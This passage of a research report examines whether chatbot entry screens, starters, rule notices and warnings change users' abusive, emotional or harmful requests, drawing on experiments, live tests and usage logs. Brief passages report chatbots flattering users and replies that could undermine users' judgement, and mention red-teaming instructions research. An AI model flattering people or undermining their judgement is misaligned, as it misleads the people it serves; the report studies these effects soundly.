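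## Experiments on inviting and discouraging harmful requests

The experiments on personal conversations gave participants no reason to ask for anything harmful. The closest evidence on harmful requests comes from studies of people who insult or sexually harass chatbots, and from tests of rules and warnings on social networks and pornography sites. None of the studies described below randomly assigned ordinary users to different versions of a chatbot's entry screen and then counted their harmful requests. A deployer that wants to know whether a name, picture or notice changes misuse therefore has to extrapolate from these studies, some of which are much closer to its situation than others.

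### Cues that may invite abuse

A name and a picture often give a chatbot an apparent gender. *Gender affordances of conversational agents* (Brahnam and De Angeli, 2012) analysed logs of conversations with nine chatterbots. Three had a male body, three had a female body, two had no body but presented as male or female, and one looked like a robot. To count abuse, the researchers built a dictionary of English sexual slang and derogatory terms. People directed more sexual attention and swear words at the chatterbots that presented as female.

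Gender affected the style of these conversations more than their subject. However, a review that covers the study, *The Impact of Pedagogical Agents' Gender on Academic Learning* (Armando, Ochs and Régner, 2022), reports some differences in subject. People used more words about physical appearance with female agents. When the agents looked adult, people also used more words about money and jobs with male agents. The review's details need some caution because it lists 19 agents, while the study's abstract describes nine.

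*Gender Bias and Conversational Agents* (2022), an ethics paper, describes a study in which a female chatterbot called Kathy received more swear words, explicit sexual demands and comments on her appearance than a chatterbot with a male avatar. Comparing logs can prove that the avatar caused the difference only if users were randomly assigned to the chatterbots and both chatterbots replied in the same way.

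University of Technology Sydney's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026) reports that in "one 2023 experiment", which it doesn't identify further, sex was the focus of 18% of interactions with a female agent, 10% with a male agent and 2% with a robot that had no gender. The male agent's 10% suggests that an apparent human gender of either kind invites some of this behaviour. Brahnam and De Angeli had similarly concluded that presenting an agent with a gender made users less inhibited. But the Sydney article doesn't say how many people took part or what else differed between the agents, so the ninefold gap between the female agent and the robot may be far from exact.

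The same article reports that a feminised chatbot at the Brazilian bank Bradesco received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in one year. This count doesn't show what share of messages were harassing or whether the chatbot's gender affected the number, because we have neither the total number of messages nor a male version of the same chatbot for comparison.

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, compared three systems that the public had used:

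- Alana v2, a social chatbot with a female name and voice, which people spoke to through Amazon's Alexa
- a version of ELIZA, which had a female-sounding name but communicated only in text
- CarbonBot, which tried to sell carbon offsets on Facebook Messenger and had no gender markers

Alana received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than ELIZA and CarbonBot, which received more general abuse and more insults to their intelligence. Because ELIZA wasn't treated the same way as Alana despite its name, Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that a name alone may not trigger strong gender stereotypes. This suggestion matters for entry screens, which usually have a name and perhaps a small picture but no voice.

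These systems differed in much more than gender. Alana was for entertainment, ELIZA imitated a therapist and CarbonBot tried to sell something. The ELIZA logs date from 2002 to 2007, and the others from 2017 to 2020. The overall shares of abuse aren't comparable either. Annotators chose an abusive rating 27% of the time for Alana, 21% for ELIZA and 7% for CarbonBot, but the researchers had searched for Alana and ELIZA conversations with offensive words, whereas they had every CarbonBot message rated.

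CarbonBot also told users that it would record conversations for research. Its low figure fits Okada's suggestion that people censor themselves when they expect somebody to read their messages. But the figure could be explained just as well by the fact that people came to CarbonBot about their flights, or that many of them probably used Messenger under their own names.

A bigger problem with applying any of this to misuse is that most insults aimed at a chatbot would not count as harmful requests. In the *ConvAbuse* data, 92% of the abuse targeted the system itself. A user who types "are you stupid" isn't asking for help with anything. A picture could double the number of insults without changing the number of requests for help with stalking. However, some scholars think that abusing a female chatbot hurts people indirectly, by making users more likely to treat women the same way. *Gender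 Bias and Conversational Agents* calls this the feedback hypothesis and takes it seriously, but acknowledges that there is no hard evidence for it.

Removing the cues wouldn't end the abuse. *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents* (De Angeli, 2009) reports that explicit verbal abuse was common regardless of the agent's appearance or the intended topic of conversation. One anonymous visitor swore at Jabberwacky, a chatterbot built for entertainment, and went on to have a long pornographic conversation with it, although it had said nothing sexual. A blander greeting probably wouldn't have deterred that visitor.

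A face may also affect users less than the early studies suggest. In an online experiment reported in *The design of neutrality*, Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) asked 359 people to rate nine computer-generated faces that looked masculine, feminine or neutral. The gender of the face alone did not significantly affect how people rated its character or how willing they were to interact with it. But the participants didn't talk to the faces, and people who give polite ratings in a survey may behave differently in an anonymous chat.

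A deployer cannot make a chatbot genderless just by changing the entry screen. New Statesman (2021) reports that Verena Rieser's team examined several systems and found that claims of being genderless did not hold up. When asked whether it is human, a system might compare itself to the Aurora Borealis, yet still have a favourite television programme. A neutral name may change only the first impression if the replies still have a persona.

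Instructions can also act as a cue. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, compared 45 versions of the instructions for safety tests in which testers try to make a model produce harmful answers. Including examples of harm in the instructions was associated with more successful attempts, and including explicit definitions of harm was associated with fewer. The testers were AI models told to seek harm, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary users.

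### Rules and warnings on other websites

The experimental evidence on discouraging bad behaviour is better, but it comes from places where people write to each other or look for pictures. The closest parallel to a rule notice on an entry screen is a field experiment on Reddit. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions*, Matias (2019) worked with a science forum of about 13 million subscribers to randomly select which discussions opened with a notice of the forum's rules. The notice listed the kinds of comment that moderators would remove, such as jokes and abuse.

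The notice raised the share of newcomers who followed the rules by more than eight percentage points. It also increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average, perhaps because people who worry about harassment felt safer joining in.

With 70% more comments from newcomers, the number of rule-breaking comments could also have gone up. Suppose newcomers would have written 100 comments without the notice, 40 of which broke the rules. With the notice, they would write 170, and if the share breaking the rules fell from 40% to 32%, about 54 comments would break them. Given the same growth and the same eight-point drop, the number of rule-breaking comments would fall only if fewer than about one in five comments broke the rules without the notice.

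Anyone whose joke was unwelcome in the science forum could easily have posted it in another Reddit forum. That was fine for the moderators, who wanted to protect their own discussions. Users moving elsewhere would be a much bigger problem for a deployer trying to stop someone from getting help with a crime.

Twitter tested a more targeted approach in a randomised experiment, reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022). Software checked tweets just before people posted them. If a tweet seemed offensive, users in one group saw a prompt to reconsider it, while the other group did not. The first group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets. When people saw the prompt, they cancelled the tweet 9% of the time, revised it 22% of the time and sent it unchanged 69% of the time.

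People who had seen the prompt also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, so its effect extended beyond the messages that triggered it. They could still have continued a quarrel on another platform or in private messages, which the experiment did not measure. A 6% reduction is modest for a warning that appeared at the ideal moment and referred to the exact words the user was about to send. A general notice that the user read ten minutes earlier, or never read, will probably have less effect.

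Warnings had a much larger effect in an experiment where people may have feared getting into trouble. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022) built a decoy website that appeared to offer pornography on the edge of legality. They randomly assigned 419 men who tried to visit it to see no warning or one of four warnings. About 73% of those who saw no warning still tried to enter the site, compared with roughly half of those who saw a warning about the legal risk.

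The experiment measured only one decision about one website. Men who turned back could have found another site within seconds, so it can't establish how much less of this material the men went on to watch. The threat was also more frightening than most chatbot rules. A rule such as "Do not use this assistant to harass anyone" doesn't mention police or consequences, and many things that deployers forbid are not crimes.

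The reThink chatbot ran on a real pornography site, the British version of Pornhub. When a user searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse, the site displayed a warning that such material is illegal, and the chatbot offered to put the user in touch with Stop It Now, a confidential helpline. The *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that these searches declined significantly while the chatbot was running, and that most people who triggered the warning did not search for such material again in the same session. The chatbot received 1,656 requests for more information and sent 490 visitors to the helpline's website.

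The decline is encouraging but hard to interpret. The evaluation tracked searches over time without a randomized control group, so publicity, changes to the site or a general trend might explain part of the decline. The warning and the chatbot were also used together, so their effects are hard to separate. People could have moved to another site or a search engine, or learned which words to avoid. The visits to the helpline are harder to explain in other ways, since people had to choose to make them, but they were a tiny fraction of the millions of warnings.

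These four interventions reached people at different moments, which affects how far each one resembles an entry screen.

| Intervention | When people saw it | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Posted rules on Reddit | Before writing a comment | Anyone who opened the discussion |
| Prompt on Twitter | After writing a tweet | People whose tweet seemed offensive |
| Warning on the decoy site | After trying to visit | Men who had already shown an interest |
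| reThink on Pornhub | After a search | People who had used a forbidden term |

Only the Reddit notice resembles a rule notice on an entry screen, because it appeared before people had done anything wrong. The other three responded to something a person had just done. A chatbot can also do this by checking each message as the user sends it, but that happens during the conversation, not on the entry screen.

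### Flags and delays in chatbots

Two studies from 2026 added warnings or obstacles to chatbots. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that uses a second language model to check each exchange, without blocking anything. A small label under the chatbot's reply shows whether the extension found a problem, such as flattery, overconfidence or an invented fact, and users can click the label for an explanation.

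In a two-week field study with 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly everyone said they had become more aware of potential harms from AI. This awareness did not necessarily lead to noticeable changes in behaviour, so it is weak evidence that users' requests changed.

None of the study's three research questions focused on harmful requests. The extension's 14 categories do include attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so a similar tool could count some harmful requests. But this study would have had very few to count. If each of the 45 people had sent 20 messages a day, they would have sent 12,600 in two weeks, including about 50 harmful ones at the 0.4% rate used in the earlier example. Two or three people could have sent most of those. The real number was probably lower, because people who agree to have their conversations analysed have good reason to avoid harmful requests.

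By contrast, an experiment needs about 55,000 independent requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harmful-request rate from 0.4% to 0.3%. Only an organisation with a busy live product can easily collect that many.

One participant's comment suggests a side effect on emotional requests. After noticing how often the chatbot flattered them, they "stopped putting so much emotion into my responses and prompts". That may have been a sensible adjustment to a sycophantic chatbot, but a warning intended to make users more careful could also lead someone who needs to talk about a bad night to say less about it.

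In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 participants complete short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions deliberately made harder to use. One rejected any prompt under 20 words, another made people draft their own answer before it replied, and a third blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once. The others hid the reply after 15 seconds, answered in a single sentence, or responded only with questions.

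All six obstacles increased people's workload, the time they took, and their sense that the writing was their own. The study also measured how well people remembered the material. It did not measure harmful requests, and the writing tasks gave people no reason to make any.

Suppose a deployer added a ten-second delay before each of the 1,000,000 requests in the earlier example, hoping to discourage some of the 4,000 harmful ones. Users would wait nearly 2,800 hours in total, and more than 99% of that time would fall on people with harmless requests. A prompt like Twitter's would take up much less of users' time, because only people whose messages look harmful see it, although it will sometimes insult an innocent user whose message the software has misclassified.

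Warnings can also lose their effect. Elangovan and colleagues note that earlier privacy and security research found people paid less attention to warnings that were repetitive or had little to do with what they were doing. On Reddit, the clearest benefits were among newcomers, who may never have seen the rules before. People who use a chatbot daily will soon stop noticing the line under the text box, so a rule notice may have most of its effect on the first visit.

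### Whether a notice advertises what it forbids

A rule notice may give people the idea of making the request it forbids. Someone who reads "Do not use this assistant to write threatening messages" may never have thought of using a chatbot for that, and may now suspect it would work. This response is consistent with cooperative inference, and the survey and drawing experiments make it more plausible, although the participants had no moral reason to hold back.

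Matias's experiment counts against the objection, because the notice named the forbidden behaviour and newcomers became more likely to follow the rules. But Reddit users already know they can post jokes or insults, so a notice forbidding jokes doesn't give them the idea. Much of what a chatbot can do is a hidden affordance in Gaver's sense, and a notice could reveal it. The notices on Twitter, the decoy site and Pornhub can't settle the question either, because people saw them only after they had already thought of the behaviour.

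Even a very small advertising effect could cancel the benefit, because so many more people have harmless intentions than harmful ones. Let k be the number of visitors who already intend to make a harmful request and r the share of them that the notice puts off. Let m be the number of other visitors and p the share of them that the notice tempts into making one. If each of these people makes one request, the notice reduces harmful requests only if

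k × r > m × p

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 visitors arrive with a harmful request in mind, and the notice discourages 10% of them, which prevents 100 requests. If it also prompts 0.1% of the other 99,000 to make a harmful request, it adds 99, and the total falls by only one. A laboratory study with a few hundred participants would be too small to detect that 0.1% effect.

The requests that a notice adds may be less dangerous than the ones it prevents, if the added requests come mostly from people idly testing the chatbot who give up at the first refusal.

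The wording of the notice probably matters too. "Do not use this assistant to hurt or harass people" reveals almost nothing about what the model can do, whereas a detailed list of prohibited tasks might give people ideas for requests. A detailed list could also be more effective, because it leaves less room for people to decide that the rule doesn't apply to them. An experiment could compare a general notice, a detailed notice and no notice. If people who saw the detailed notice made more of the requests it named than people who saw no notice, the list would have encouraged those requests.

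### People who carry on or go elsewhere

The other doubt about notices is that they affect only people who weren't serious. The Twitter experiment gives this some support, since people sent more than two-thirds of the flagged tweets unchanged. While developing their 20-word minimum, Chen and Gero found that people could easily get around a simple length requirement, so they added a check that rejected padding. A motivated user will likewise find the easiest way past a chatbot's obstacle if it is only mildly annoying.

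The decoy website provides the best evidence that a warning can deter people who already have a purpose. Its visitors had acted on their interest, and a warning still turned many of them back. However, some of them may have been only curious. A man who clicks on an advertisement for pornography has also put in much less time and effort than someone who has spent weeks planning to harm a former partner.

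A notice that deters only curious users may prevent little harm if determined users do most of the damage. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful requests come from curious people and do one unit of harm each on average, while the other 100 come from determined people and do 50 units each. A notice that stops half of the curious requests and none of the determined ones reduces harmful requests by 45%, but it prevents only 450 of the 5,900 units of harm, or less than 8%. These numbers are invented, and the balance will be different for some kinds of misuse, such as casual harassment, which can do a lot of damage because so many people take part. But a deployer that counts all harmful requests equally could easily overestimate how much harm its notice prevents.

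People who are put off by a notice on one chatbot can open another, or run a freely available model on their own computer, where no deployer's notice will appear. Discouraging them could therefore reduce or increase total misuse. Someone acting on a passing impulse may lose interest before finding an alternative, while someone who switches may end up using a system with weaker safeguards. The deployer can't tell these cases apart from its own logs, because in both the person stops using the chatbot.

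With users' consent, a browser extension that worked across several chatbots could record where people went next. But the people most likely to look for a more permissive chatbot are also the least likely to install the extension.

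## Live tests and usage logs from deployed chatbots

People who open a live chatbot come for their own reasons and can leave whenever they like, so a deployer can learn more from their behaviour than from that of paid participants with a set task. In published live tests, companies show different suggestions to different users and mostly count clicks. In published analyses of usage logs, they sort large numbers of conversations by topic, but without random assignment. The most useful study would randomly assign entry screens and compare the topics of people's requests, but none of the studies below does this.

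### How IceBreaker chooses its starters

ByteDance's IceBreaker, the personalised system behind the cosplay starter mentioned earlier, targets the roughly 20% of users who open the product and leave without starting a conversation. Zheng and colleagues think these users often have only a vague need and a narrow idea of what the chatbot can do, which is close to the gulf of envisioning. Some probably opened the app by accident or only wanted to reread an old answer, and no starter would help them.

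IceBreaker starts with short summaries of a user's past sessions and tries to predict which interests the user will return to. The team trained a scoring model for this. A session was a positive example if the user later returned to the same specific subject. Sessions the user never returned to were negative examples, as were other people's sessions. IceBreaker keeps only the summaries that score above a threshold, which is higher for more active users. For the cosplay fan, it kept anime, cosplay and AI, and dropped requests to translate a Latin article and help plan a weekend.

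A language model then writes starters about those interests. It first learned from another model's examples, written under the rules against medical, sensitive and negative topics mentioned earlier. The team then trained it to prefer some lists of starters to others, using this score:

score of a list = average predicted engagement + λ × variety

Predicted engagement combines the chance that the user will respond to a starter and the number of sessions likely to follow. Variety measures how much the starters in a list differ in meaning, and λ sets how much variety counts. Suppose a list of anime questions has a predicted engagement of 0.30 and a variety of 0.2, while a mixed list has 0.27 and 0.6. The mixed list scores higher when λ is 0.1, at 0.33 to 0.32, but the anime list scores higher when λ is 0.05, at 0.31 to 0.30.

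Without the variety term, the starters were more repetitive. A version trained on user responses alone scored 12.9 on a measure of distinct keywords, against 28.8 with the term. Even with the term, variety fell from 6.3 distinct interest categories to 5.3 as the team retrained the system on newer data. Zheng and colleagues put this down to the ranking model favouring a narrower set of high-scoring interests. Repeated retraining could therefore lead a deployer to promote a handful of subjects without intending to.

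The score has no term for harm or for how useful the resulting conversation is. ByteDance handles safety separately, with rules for the training examples and classifiers that check for problematic starters in the live product.

### What the month-long test found

In the live test, the comparison group saw starters that an older system retrieved from an existing stock. For the cosplay fan, these included "How to spend a fulfilling vacation?" The results table gives changes in parts per thousand. A reader of the abstract could easily mistake these for percentages, which would make every effect look ten times larger.

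| Outcome | Relative change, parts per thousand | Relative change, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per starter shown | +94.25 | +9.4% |
| Days of use in a seven-day window | +1.84 | +0.18% |
| Sessions per user | +1.59 | +0.16% |
| Share of active users who started a conversation | +1.27 | +0.13% |

All four changes were statistically significant. Still, if 8,000 of every 10,000 users would have started a conversation anyway, an increase of 0.13% adds about ten people. The other 1,990 or so still leave without typing anything, so better starters did not remove the barrier to starting a conversation. In a product with 100 million users, however, ten in 10,000 comes to 100,000 people, which explains why ByteDance would make the effort.

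Clicks rose by a much larger percentage than conversations, so some of the extra clicks probably replaced messages that people would otherwise have typed. Assuming that each click begins a session and that both groups saw equally many starters, the extra clicks could all be new sessions only if fewer than about 1.7% of sessions had begun with a click before. If the true share was 5%, about two-thirds of the extra clicks came from people who would have had a session anyway. Similarly, a simpler version of the system raised clicks by 5.6% without significantly increasing the share of users who started a conversation.

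When the team only gave a language model the session summaries and told it to write personalised starters, people clicked them 1.6% less often than the old ones.

IceBreaker's starters covered more topics than the old ones. They also leaned more towards psychology, entertainment, and anime, comics and games than the interests they came from did. Zheng and colleagues do not report the topics of the messages people typed. But a clicked starter is itself a request, so the mix of requests almost certainly changed a little. The size of the change depends on the share of requests that come from clicks. If clicked starters make up 3% of all requests, and psychology's share of clicked starters rises by 10 percentage points, its share of all requests rises by only 0.3 points.

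The shift towards psychology does not show that IceBreaker led users to make more emotional requests. A question about personality types would count as psychology, but the rule against sensitive and negative topics would probably exclude a question about a painful breakup. The test therefore provides little evidence about a starter such as "Talk through your day", and none about misuse, which the team did not measure.

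Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the system has trouble with new users because it needs a history to work from. In theory, starters should influence newcomers most, so a test among people with long histories may underestimate how much good starters can help first-time users.

### Tests of follow-up suggestions

Tests on two other products have shown larger changes in clicks, but for suggestions that appear after a reply. In *From Clicks to Preference*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that suggests three possible next messages to users of Cici, another ByteDance chatbot. They compared several versions for seven days, each on 5% of user traffic. The best version got 34% more clicks than suggestions from a model given only written instructions.

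Users of Cici tended to click the first suggestion because it came first. To reduce this bias, the team trained its preference model only on cases where a user had skipped the first suggestion and clicked a later one. Comparing starters by click counts has the same problem, since a starter about recipes may seem popular only because it is at the top.

Under the team's quality rules, reviewers rejected suggestions for things the chatbot couldn't do, such as making a video. Gaver would call these suggestions false affordances. Reviewers also rejected suggestions that presumed to know the user's feelings or opinions. For example, if a user had only asked where to take their boyfriend for dinner, the follow-up "Why does my boyfriend make me so unhappy?" would break this rule.

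Yin and colleagues also checked whether the system correctly offered no suggestions in 200 conversations they had labelled unsafe. The original version did so in 75.5% of them, and the version that got the most clicks did so in 90.5%. In the earlier example of 4,000 harmful requests, that improvement would cut the number followed by suggestions from 980 to 380. This offline check did not measure what users went on to ask. If a user asks how to get into someone's phone, a suggestion might lead to a more specific version of that request or to advice on repairing the user's own phone.

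Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search*, report a bigger change at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Their system tracks the user's goal and drops old context when it changes, so someone who moves from asking about food allergies to asking about the stock market stops seeing suggestions about food. The share of replies after which users clicked a suggestion rose from 10.2% to 25.3%. Li and colleagues describe no random assignment and don't say how long they measured each version, so other changes in the product or its users could account for part of the increase.

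If users click a suggestion after one reply in four, the people who design the suggestions have considerable influence over what users ask next. That rate is well below the one in the PromptPilot experiment, where participants worked on set tasks and suggestions made up 53% of the prompts they sent. The products and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is consistent with the view that laboratory participants accept suggestions more readily than people with their own purposes.

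Baidu's rules forbid suggestions that involve adult content, sensitive topics or anything excessively violent or discomforting, but they do not rule out all emotional subjects. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks "How to manage emotions?" and the system suggests building long-term habits, finding books on the subject and trying something to improve their mood straight away. These suggestions could turn a single question into a longer conversation about the user's feelings, but Li and colleagues did not study this effect or measure misuse.

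More varied suggestions seem to attract more clicks, up to a point. When the Baidu system generated its candidate suggestions in one group, 22.5% of replies led to a click. The rate rose to 25.3% with four groups, which produced more varied candidates, but fell to 24.2% with eight. Another Baidu paper, *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also combines predicted clicks with a preference for variety.

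These papers only compare different suggestions with each other. None of the teams reports a group that saw no suggestions, so the tests can't establish how much people's requests would change if the suggestions were removed.

### Emotional requests in usage logs

Usage logs cover the topics that the live tests leave out. In the OpenAI data described earlier, 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Another 0.4% were games and role-play, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

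Anthropic looked for emotional use in 4,459,238 randomly sampled conversations with Claude. It defined affective conversations as personal exchanges in which people had emotional or psychological needs, including coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic or sexual roleplay. ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* reports that these made up 2.9% of conversations, and that companionship and roleplay made up less than 0.5%.

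In the newer Claude data, people sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of conversations. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found about 38,000 requests for guidance. The figure doesn't show that emotional use of Claude has doubled, because the newer category includes questions such as whether to accept a job offer and excludes conversations in which someone wants company but no advice.

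The figures for Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, are very different. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users, 244 of whom also donated their chat histories, which contained 4,363 sessions and more than 400,000 messages. The researchers used language models to identify the main topics.

| Product | What the share refers to | Category | Share |
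|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT | Messages | Games and role-play | 0.4% |
| Claude, earlier study | Conversations | Affective conversations | 2.9% |
| Claude, 2026 | Conversations, after filtering for unique users | Personal guidance | About 6% |
| Character.AI | Probably people | Emotional and social support | 80.3% |
| Character.AI | Probably people | Romantic and intimate roleplay | 68.0% |
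| Character.AI | Probably people | Risky and dark roleplay | 30.7% |

The Character.AI percentages are probably the shares of donors who discussed each topic at least once, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as shares of sessions. All six percentages in their table of topics correspond to whole numbers of people out of 244. For example, the figure for emotional and social support is 80.33%, which is 196 of 244.

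The share of donors with at least one emotional session can be much higher than the share of sessions that are emotional. Each donor contributed about 18 sessions on average. If 6% of sessions were emotional and were spread randomly among donors, about 67% of donors would have had at least one. Emotional sessions probably cluster in a few people, which would lower that number. Even so, most of a product's users could have at least one emotional session when its share of emotional sessions is close to Claude's.

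The emotional share also depends on whether messages or conversations are counted. If 100 conversations have ten messages each, and six of those conversations include three messages about the user's feelings, the emotional share is 6% of conversations but only 1.8% of messages. The share of messages could be the higher one if emotional conversations run much longer than others.

The Character.AI participants were also unusual. They had used the service for over a month and talked to at least three characters, so the sample excludes people who tried it once and lost interest. Participants who donated their chats to the researchers received an extra $20. People with the most embarrassing conversations may have refused, while those who talked about personal matters with some pride may have been keen to donate.

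People's stated reasons for using a chatbot can also differ from how they use it. Only 11.8% of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, yet 51.1% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with the character they talked to most. Someone who came for entertainment may have become attached over time, or may have been describing the character's fictional role as a friend. If a deployer asks users about their purpose on the entry screen, the answers may not predict all their later requests.

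Averages also hide a small number of heavy users. In the four-week experiment with daily prompts, most people used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes a day, but a few used it far more. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the most common setting among the top tenth of participants by usage was the engaging voice with no assigned topic. Two hundred emotional messages could come from 200 people having one bad night or from one person who writes all day, and a deployer would want to respond very differently to the two cases.

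### Device, time of day and season

Requests can change a lot while the entry screen stays the same. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025, excluding business and school accounts. Software labelled each conversation with a topic and an intent, such as searching for information or seeking advice.

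On phones, health and fitness was the most common topic at every hour and in every month. On computers, work and career overtook technology between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy moved up the ranking at night. Programming was more common than games on weekdays but less common at weekends. Conversations about relationships rose around Valentine's Day.

Copilot's greeting may have varied with the device or date, and its midnight and noon users were not all the same people. Still, the ranking of topics can change within a single day for reasons unrelated to the design. For example, office workers would ask about work during office hours even without a new conversation starter.

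Costa-Gomes and colleagues report ranks, which don't show how large these changes were. If health made up 12.0% of requests and technology 11.9%, a shift of 0.2 points could swap them. A topic could also double from 0.5% to 1% and remain far outside the top ten. The ranking isn't enough to estimate the share of emotional requests either. Neither relationships nor personal growth, which includes mental health, was in the overall top five, but some conversations under health and fitness were presumably emotional too.

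Microsoft has continued to study this part of its logs. *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, analysed more than half a million conversations about health and wellbeing from January 2026. The popularity of the subject suggests that starters have a limited effect. ByteDance kept medical topics out of its starter examples, but people with a worrying symptom are likely to ask about it even if the screen doesn't suggest it. Starters should matter more for things that people haven't thought of asking.

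Requests to Copilot also changed over the year. Between January and September, programming became much less common, while society, culture and history became more common. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that existing users broadened their habits and that newer, less technical users joined. Very short or vague conversations, such as "Hi Copilot", also became much rarer. Users may have learned what Copilot was for, as Okada's findings would suggest. If the entry screen had been redesigned during those months, the drop in such conversations could easily have been attributed to the redesign.

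ChatGPT shows a similar drift. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Part of this shift may be work moving to enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which OpenAI excludes from these data. If an employer buys business accounts for its staff, their work messages disappear from the consumer figures even though they are asking for the same things as before.

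Chatbot use can change over time because different people join, as well as because existing users change what they do. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the public WildChat collection. It grouped Bing Copilot users by the date of their first conversation and found that the overall trends reflected differences between people who had joined at different times, not changes in what individual users did.

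Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 2% of their requests are about their feelings. Another 500,000 people then join, each sending as many requests as an existing user, and 5% of their requests are about their feelings. The overall share rises by half, from 2% to 3%, even though the existing users have not changed. If the deployer had added an emotional starter that month, the starter would appear to have caused the increase.

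### Harmful content in the logs

None of these logs gives a rate of harmful requests. Microsoft's list of Copilot topics has no category for them, so a question about secretly tracking a partner would probably appear under relationships or technology. The published rankings would not show whether such questions had become more common.

The Character.AI category closest to harmful requests, risky and dark roleplay, covers dangerous and illegal behaviour but also dark fantasy, morbid curiosity and humour that tests boundaries. Seventy-five of the 244 donors seem to have had at least one such conversation. This is not the share of people who made harmful requests, because writing a scene in which a character robs a bank does not give practical help with robbing one. A real request for help can also be hidden inside a story, and a topic label wouldn't distinguish it from ordinary fiction.

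In another study, Anthropic examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot could seriously undermine a person's own judgement. It found potential for severe cases in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. These often involved people who repeatedly asked for guidance on personal and emotional decisions. Asking whether to leave a husband is a legitimate request, so such cases should be classed as bad replies rather than misuse. Users tended to view these exchanges favourably, so a deployer could not rely on thumbs-up ratings to find them.

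Outside researchers have often used WildChat and another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose conversations date mostly from 2023. Both came from free services whose users agreed to share what they wrote. Researchers have run toxicity classifiers on these collections, but toxicity is a poor substitute for the rate of harmful requests because the classifiers detect abusive, sexual or violent language. They may miss "How can I read my wife's messages without her noticing?", which contains no offensive words, and flag a fight scene that a novelist pastes in. A difference in toxicity between the collections could come from the users, the models available at the time or the classifier, and it would be a weak guide to how people behave on today's products.

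### Why different products can't be compared as an experiment

Character.AI has many intimate conversations and Claude has few, as we would expect if the entry screen had a strong effect. But comparing the two services is not a reliable test of their entry screens. Character.AI users browse a catalogue that includes romantic partners, fictional characters, mentors and therapists, while Anthropic says that Claude is not designed for emotional support and connection.

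But most people know roughly what these products are for before they open them. They have good reason to choose Character.AI for a romantic story and Claude for debugging a program. If the two services swapped entry screens, many Character.AI users would still search for their characters, and many Claude users would still paste in their code. Character.AI's catalogue may still encourage some people to try a romantic conversation they hadn't planned, but we can't tell from the logs how many.

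People who seek companionship from chatbots also differ from other users in ways that affect what they ask. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say companionship was their main reason for using it, and more willing to share personal things with a chatbot. A product that attracts isolated people will receive more emotional requests even if its text box is blank.

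The mix of users can also change as one product grows. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and in more countries during the first quarter. A comparison of ChatGPT with Claude in January could therefore give a different result from one in April, even if neither entry screen changed.

Several other differences would remain even if two products had the same users:

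- **The model.** A model that tells good stories gives people a reason to ask for more of them, while one that handles distress badly may drive them away after the first attempt.
- **The filters.** Users who get a refusal may stop asking, so a strict service can have a low harmful-request rate because its users have learned what it refuses. Filters could also raise the rate if people send the same request five times in different words.
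- **Marketing.** An advertisement for a "companion" creates expectations before anyone reads the greeting.
- **The classifier.** Anthropic's broad category of personal guidance would produce a higher figure than OpenAI's narrower category of relationships and personal reflection even if the requests on both services were identical.

A deployer can remove some of these differences by comparing its own product before and after a redesign. But the users, the model and the time of year may also differ between the two periods. If the deployer adds a starter about relationships on 10 February and checks the logs a week later, the rise in relationship questions around Valentine's Day will make the starter look effective. Only randomly assigning users to the old or new screen during the same period protects against all three problems.

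Differences in classification are easier to fix. In 2026, Anthropic began a pilot with outside research groups in which Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions the researchers wrote. If several companies allowed this, researchers could apply the same questions to every company's logs, such as whether the user's first message was about their own feelings. They could then compare chatbots on the same measures for the first time, though the results could still differ because different people choose to use each chatbot.

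## Audits and incidents involving chatbot design

Some of the best-known evidence about chatbot design comes from public incidents and audits. After an incident, journalists or researchers reconstruct what happened. In an audit, testers select messages to send to a product and grade its replies. Both can provide much more detail about a harm than click counts, but the cases below have no comparison group of ordinary users who saw a different design.

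### Grok's image tools

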